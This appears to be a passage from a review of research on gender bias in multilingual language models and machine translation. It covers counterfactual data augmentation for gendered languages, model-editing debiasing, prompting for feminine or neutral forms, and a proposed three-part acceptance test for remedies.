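The objection applies more strongly to *Cross-Lingual Gender Bias in LLMs through Workplace Scenario Simulations* (2025). In this study, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o4-mini wrote 4,050 dialogues in French, German or Russian about promoting an employee, introducing a mentor or nominating someone for an award. Most of the English prompts referred to the employee as "they". A program counted the gendered words in the dialogues, and about 60% were masculine.

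The count treats nearly every gendered word in a dialogue as referring to the employee, including German articles and adjectives that belong to nouns for things, such as *der Vertrag* ("the contract"). A dialogue about a woman will therefore contain many masculine words too. In German, the masculine share averaged over the three scenarios was almost identical for all three models, as one would expect if most of the counted words belonged to nouns for things.

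| Model | French | German | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70% | 60% | 71% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 59% | 59% | 55% |
| o4-mini | 58% | 59% | 59% |

GPT-4o's higher shares in French and Russian are more informative. The three models wrote about the same jobs and situations, so they should have used similar nouns for things, and GPT-4o probably wrote about men more often in those languages.

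Another result from the same study casts doubt on whether the 60% figure reflects the employees' gender. GPT-4o judged a sample of the dialogues and attributed the expertise to a woman in 65% of the German ones and to a man in 34%. The expert is usually the employee under discussion, so many of these employees were presumably women. The promotion prompts asked the model to suggest a name for the employee, so counting those names would be a simpler test.

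## Reducing stereotypes without breaking agreement

A method for reducing stereotypes has to remove the link between Dutch *loodgieter* ("plumber") and men while keeping the link between German *Ärztin* ("female doctor") and the article *die*, which grammar requires. The corrected model should write *zij* ("she") when the text identifies the plumber as a woman, and avoid assigning a gender when the text gives none.

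### Swapping the gender of a whole sentence

In English, a program can balance the training text by adding copies of sentences with the gendered words swapped. *Exploring and Mitigating Gender Bias in Encoder-Based Transformer Models* (2025), for example, pairs "the guy programmed at his computer" with "the woman programmed at her computer". In Spanish, the words that agree with a swapped noun must change too. Replacing only the noun in *El ingeniero alemán es muy experto* ("The German engineer is very skilled") gives *El ingeniera alemán es muy experto*, where *El*, *alemán* and *experto* no longer agree with the noun.

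Zmigrod, Mielke and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Mitigating Gender Stereotypes in Languages with Rich Morphology*, developed a method that changes the other words too:

1. Analyse the sentence. A program finds each word's dictionary form, part of speech, gender and number, and works out which words depend on which.
2. Change the gender of the person noun, here *ingeniero*, from masculine to feminine.
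3. Infer which other words must change. *El*, *alemán* and *experto* all describe the engineer, so they become feminine. *Es* ("is") and *muy* ("very") have no gender and stay the same.
4. Put each word into its new form. A second program turns *experto* plus "feminine singular" into *experta*.

The result is *La ingeniera alemana es muy experta*, and the training text keeps both versions.

The third step gives every combination of genders a score. The score is higher when linked words agree. It is also higher when words keep their original gender, which stops the program from making unnecessary changes. Zmigrod and colleagues set the factor for keeping a word's gender to about 2.7. Suppose agreement with the noun contributes a factor of 8 and a clash a factor of 1. After *ingeniera*, the feminine *alemana* then scores 8 and the unchanged *alemán* scores 2.7, so the program gives *alemana*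 a probability of 8 / 10.7, or 75%.

Because the program uses the links between words, it can in principle handle *El ingeniero alto construyó un muro alto* ("The tall engineer built a high wall"), where only the first *alto* should become *alta* because the second describes the wall.

Native speakers prepared correct versions of 136 Spanish and 111 Hebrew sentences. Excluding the noun changed at the start, the program produced the right form for 90% of the Spanish words and 87% of the Hebrew ones. These scores are less impressive than they seem. The detailed Spanish results imply that only about a fifth of the scored words needed a new gender, so a program that changed only that first noun would have got about 80% of the genders right. The actual program found 74% of the words that needed changing.

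It handled nouns joined by "and" particularly poorly. In *Él es un ingeniero y escritor* ("He is an engineer and writer"), it may change *ingeniero* and leave *escritor* unchanged, because it doesn't detect that both refer to the same person.

### What the swapped text changed

Zmigrod and colleagues trained small language models on Wikipedia text in Spanish, Hebrew, French and Italian, with and without the extra sentences. They compared the probabilities of short phrases, such as these for "the good engineer". The numbers are log probabilities, so the most probable phrase has the number closest to zero.

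| Phrase | Original text | Only the noun swapped | Whole sentence changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *el ingeniero bueno* | −27.6 | −27.8 | −28.5 |
| *la ingeniera buena* | −31.3 | −31.6 | −30.5 |
| *el ingeniera bueno* (ungrammatical) | −32.2 | −27.1 | −33.5 |

With the full method, the gap in log probability between the two grammatical phrases fell from 3.7 to 2.0. If these are natural logarithms, the masculine phrase went from being about 41 times as probable as the feminine one to about 7 times as probable. Swapping only the noun made the ungrammatical phrase the most probable of the three.

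The full method reduced the gap by an average factor of 2.5 across the four languages, ranging from 1.2 in Italian to 5.0 in Spanish. The paper's abstract reports no loss of grammaticality, but its results section reports Hebrew as an exception.

Zmigrod and colleagues call this gap stereotyping, but it also includes any general preference for masculine forms. The person's gender and the word ending change together, as they do in the German half of BEC-Pro. Adding many feminine nouns could therefore shrink the gap even if the differences between jobs stayed the same. Zmigrod and colleagues also report less stereotyping for Spanish nouns that appear in one gender at least 75% of the time, which is better evidence. They did not test whether the models followed a stated gender.

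For Dutch, the extra text should also contain *De vrouw is directeur*. Pairing *De man is directeur* only with *De vrouw is directrice* gives the model no example of a woman called *directeur*, so it could learn to rely even more on the ending and still treat *directeur* as male.

### Later attempts

Researchers still use swapping, often in a simpler form. *From Measurement to Mitigation* (2025) applied it to Maltese, which marks gender, using a script and a word list. The script changed 17.4% of the sentences, and the originals stayed in the training text. A word list doesn't show whether *alto* describes an engineer or a wall, so text swapped this way needs a separate check for agreement. *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models* (2026) continues the work on swapping.

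Training on swapped English text does not reliably reduce bias in other languages. *Bias Beyond English* (2025) cites an earlier study in which this training increased the bias of a multilingual BERT in French and German.

Balancing the text may not be enough even in the right language. *Voice, Bias, and Coreference* (2025), a study of speech translation, found that 173 of the 197 feminine terms a model produced in Spanish were more common in the masculine in its training data. The model evidently did not just copy each term's more frequent gender, so balancing those frequencies might leave other sources of bias in place.

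In *Dual Debiasing*, Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil (2025) changed a trained model rather than its training text. They used 219 job titles to find directions inside the model that carry stereotypes, and 13 pairs such as "king" and "queen" to find directions that carry factual gender. Their simple method removes every stereotype direction, while the dual method keeps those that mainly carry factual gender. This is the reverse of removing a grammatical direction to expose the stereotype.

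They tested both methods on ALMA-R 13B, a translation model. In the table, the stereotype gap is how much better the model does on people whose gender fits the job's stereotype than on people whose gender doesn't, and the male–female gap is how much better it does on men than on women. Both gaps are measured on WinoMT sentences that state the person's gender.

| Language | Version | Stereotype gap | Male–female gap | Translation quality |
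|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | original | 30.5 | 3.7 | 86.7 |
| German | simple | 20.5 | 10.0 | 85.3 |
| German | dual, sparing few directions | 22.6 | 3.3 | 85.1 |
| German | dual, sparing more | 22.1 | −10.1 | 85.4 |
| Czech | original | 26.3 | 2.1 | 89.7 |
| Czech | simple | 21.6 | 17.7 | 88.6 |
| Czech | dual, sparing few directions | 18.0 | 14.6 | 88.5 |
| Czech | dual, sparing more | 22.4 | 7.2 | 88.8 |

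The simple method cut the German stereotype gap by a third but nearly tripled the male–female gap. In Czech, the male–female gap grew from 2.1 to 17.7. The dual method fixed this in German but only partly in Czech. The paper counts a lower male–female gap as better, but a change from 10.0 to −10.1 is no improvement, because the model now does worse on men by about as much as it did on women. Translation quality fell slightly in every case.

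### Asking for feminine, paired or neutral forms

A prompt can change the output without changing the model. Hackenbuchner and colleagues asked GPT-4o to retranslate the 30 sentences from their test that had no adjectives, this time giving every possible gender alternative.

| | German | Spanish | Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| alternatives per sentence | 3.8 | 2.6 | 2.7 |
| correct | 89% | 93% | 99% |
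| masculine | 29% | 43% | 7% |
| feminine | 29% | 39% | 36% |
| both forms together | 6% | 3% | 1% |
| neutral or inclusive | 17% | 8% | 54% |

GPT-4o's masculine default almost disappears, but largely because the model was prompted to give all the forms. The result shows that it can produce the feminine titles, but not that it has stopped defaulting to masculine ones when prompted differently. The smaller EuroLLM 9B mostly gave unusable answers to the same prompt.

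A more demanding instruction is to use a gendered form only when the source states the gender. In *Mind the Inclusivity Gap*, Savoldi, Attanasio and colleagues (2025) gave this instruction to five models translating from English into German, Spanish, Italian and Greek. Each model first had to label the sentence as gendered or neutral. The models were good at this, and they usually translated stated genders correctly. But they often labelled a sentence neutral and then wrote a masculine translation. A neutral German translation of "pensioners" would be *die Menschen in Rente* ("people in retirement") instead of the masculine *die Rentner*. Detailed guidelines helped, especially with the larger models.

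Sitaram, de Wynter and colleagues (2025), in *A Multilingual, Culture-First Approach to Addressing Misgendering in LLM Applications*, wrote separate instructions for each language and had native speakers review them. The German ones recommend endings such as *-kraft* and *-personal* and, for real people, the pronouns they prefer. GPT-4o then summarised meetings with and without the instructions. Averaged over the languages that people evaluated, the share of summaries that assumed an unstated gender fell from 70% to 24%, and the share that got a stated gender wrong fell from 26% to 14%. In Spanish, however, mistakes about stated genders became slightly more common. GPT-4o also graded the summaries, and its grades showed an improvement in Spanish, so relying on them alone would have missed the increase in mistakes.

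The choice of form also affects what a model writes next. In the German experiment by Bartl, Murphy and Leavy, paired forms and spellings such as *Tierärzt\*innen* made *Frauen* ("women") more probable than the masculine title did. The asterisk had the largest effect, though *Männer* ("men") was still more probable than *Frauen*.

### Visible women or neutral titles?

The dispute over whether job titles should make women visible or leave gender out also affects what a model should write. Polish guidelines in *Integrating gender inclusivity into large language models via instruction tuning* (2025) treat *dyrektor Kwiatkowska* as exclusionary and recommend *dyrektorka* for a female director. Supporters of neutral titles can point to the job-matching system that returned more junior posts for *abogada* than for *abogado*.

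The evidence supports part of each position. Naming women makes readers think of them more often, which is useful in a job advertisement. Software that ranks applicants, however, should ignore the gendered endings of job titles. Neutral wording is also harder in some languages than in others. Klein and colleagues point out that Dutch has few truly neutral job titles, so a "neutral" Dutch text often uses historically male forms.

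Paired forms such as *Ingenieurinnen und Ingenieure* leave out people who are neither women nor men. Neutral wording includes them but doesn't make them visible, so some people prefer new pronouns and endings, though usage is far from settled. German speakers whom Sitaram and colleagues consulted disagreed about the asterisk, and the German and Spanish language authorities discourage such forms. *GRUFF* accepted any new pronoun with any gender-neutral German title, because speakers haven't agreed on which belong together.

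Translation systems rarely find a suitable form by themselves. When Hackenbuchner and colleagues gave them sentences that used "their" for one person, no system produced neutral translations more than 7% of the time in German, and none produced any in Spanish. Some systems translated a single firefighter as a plural. When a model refers to a known person, it should therefore use the title and pronoun that the person uses, even if it defaults to neutral forms for strangers.

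### An acceptance test for remedies

Whatever the method, a remedy should pass three checks, preferably on job titles and sentence patterns that its developers did not use to build it:

1. The stereotype effect falls. When the text leaves the gender open, the share of feminine answers differs less between male-majority and female-majority jobs.
2. The model follows explicit subject cues. It continues with *zij* after *De vrouw is loodgieter* and with *hij* after *De man is kapper* ("The man is a hairdresser"). Results for women and men need separate rows.
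3. Agreement holds. The model still prefers *la ingeniera experta* to *la ingeniera experto*, and *la torre alta* ("the high tower") to *la torre alto*. Dutch has less agreement to damage, but the model should still choose correctly between *de* and *het* and not call a man *directrice*.

A single bias score can hide a failure. In this invented example, a lower score is better, and the score is the average of two gaps. The first is the stereotype effect, and the second is the difference in accuracy between cases where the stated gender fits the stereotype and cases where it contradicts it.

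| | Before | Remedy A | Remedy B | Remedy C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| stereotype effect, gender not stated | 40 points | 10 points | 11 points | 20 points |
| accuracy, stated gender fits stereotype | 96% | 80% | 95% | 96% |
| accuracy, stated gender contradicts it | 76% | 70% | 90% | 88% |
| correct agreement | 98% | 98% | 84% | 98% |
| overall bias score | 30 | 10 | 8 | 14 |

Remedy B has the best score but makes agreement errors in 16% of cases. Remedy A narrows the accuracy gap by making the model worse at following stated genders of both kinds. Only remedy C passes all three checks, and it has the worst score of the three.

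*FairTranslate* (2025) found a similar effect in translation from English into French. Prompts that asked for inclusive language improved inclusive translations in three of four models, but tended to make ordinary masculine and feminine translations worse. The gap between the genders narrowed partly because the masculine translations worsened the most.
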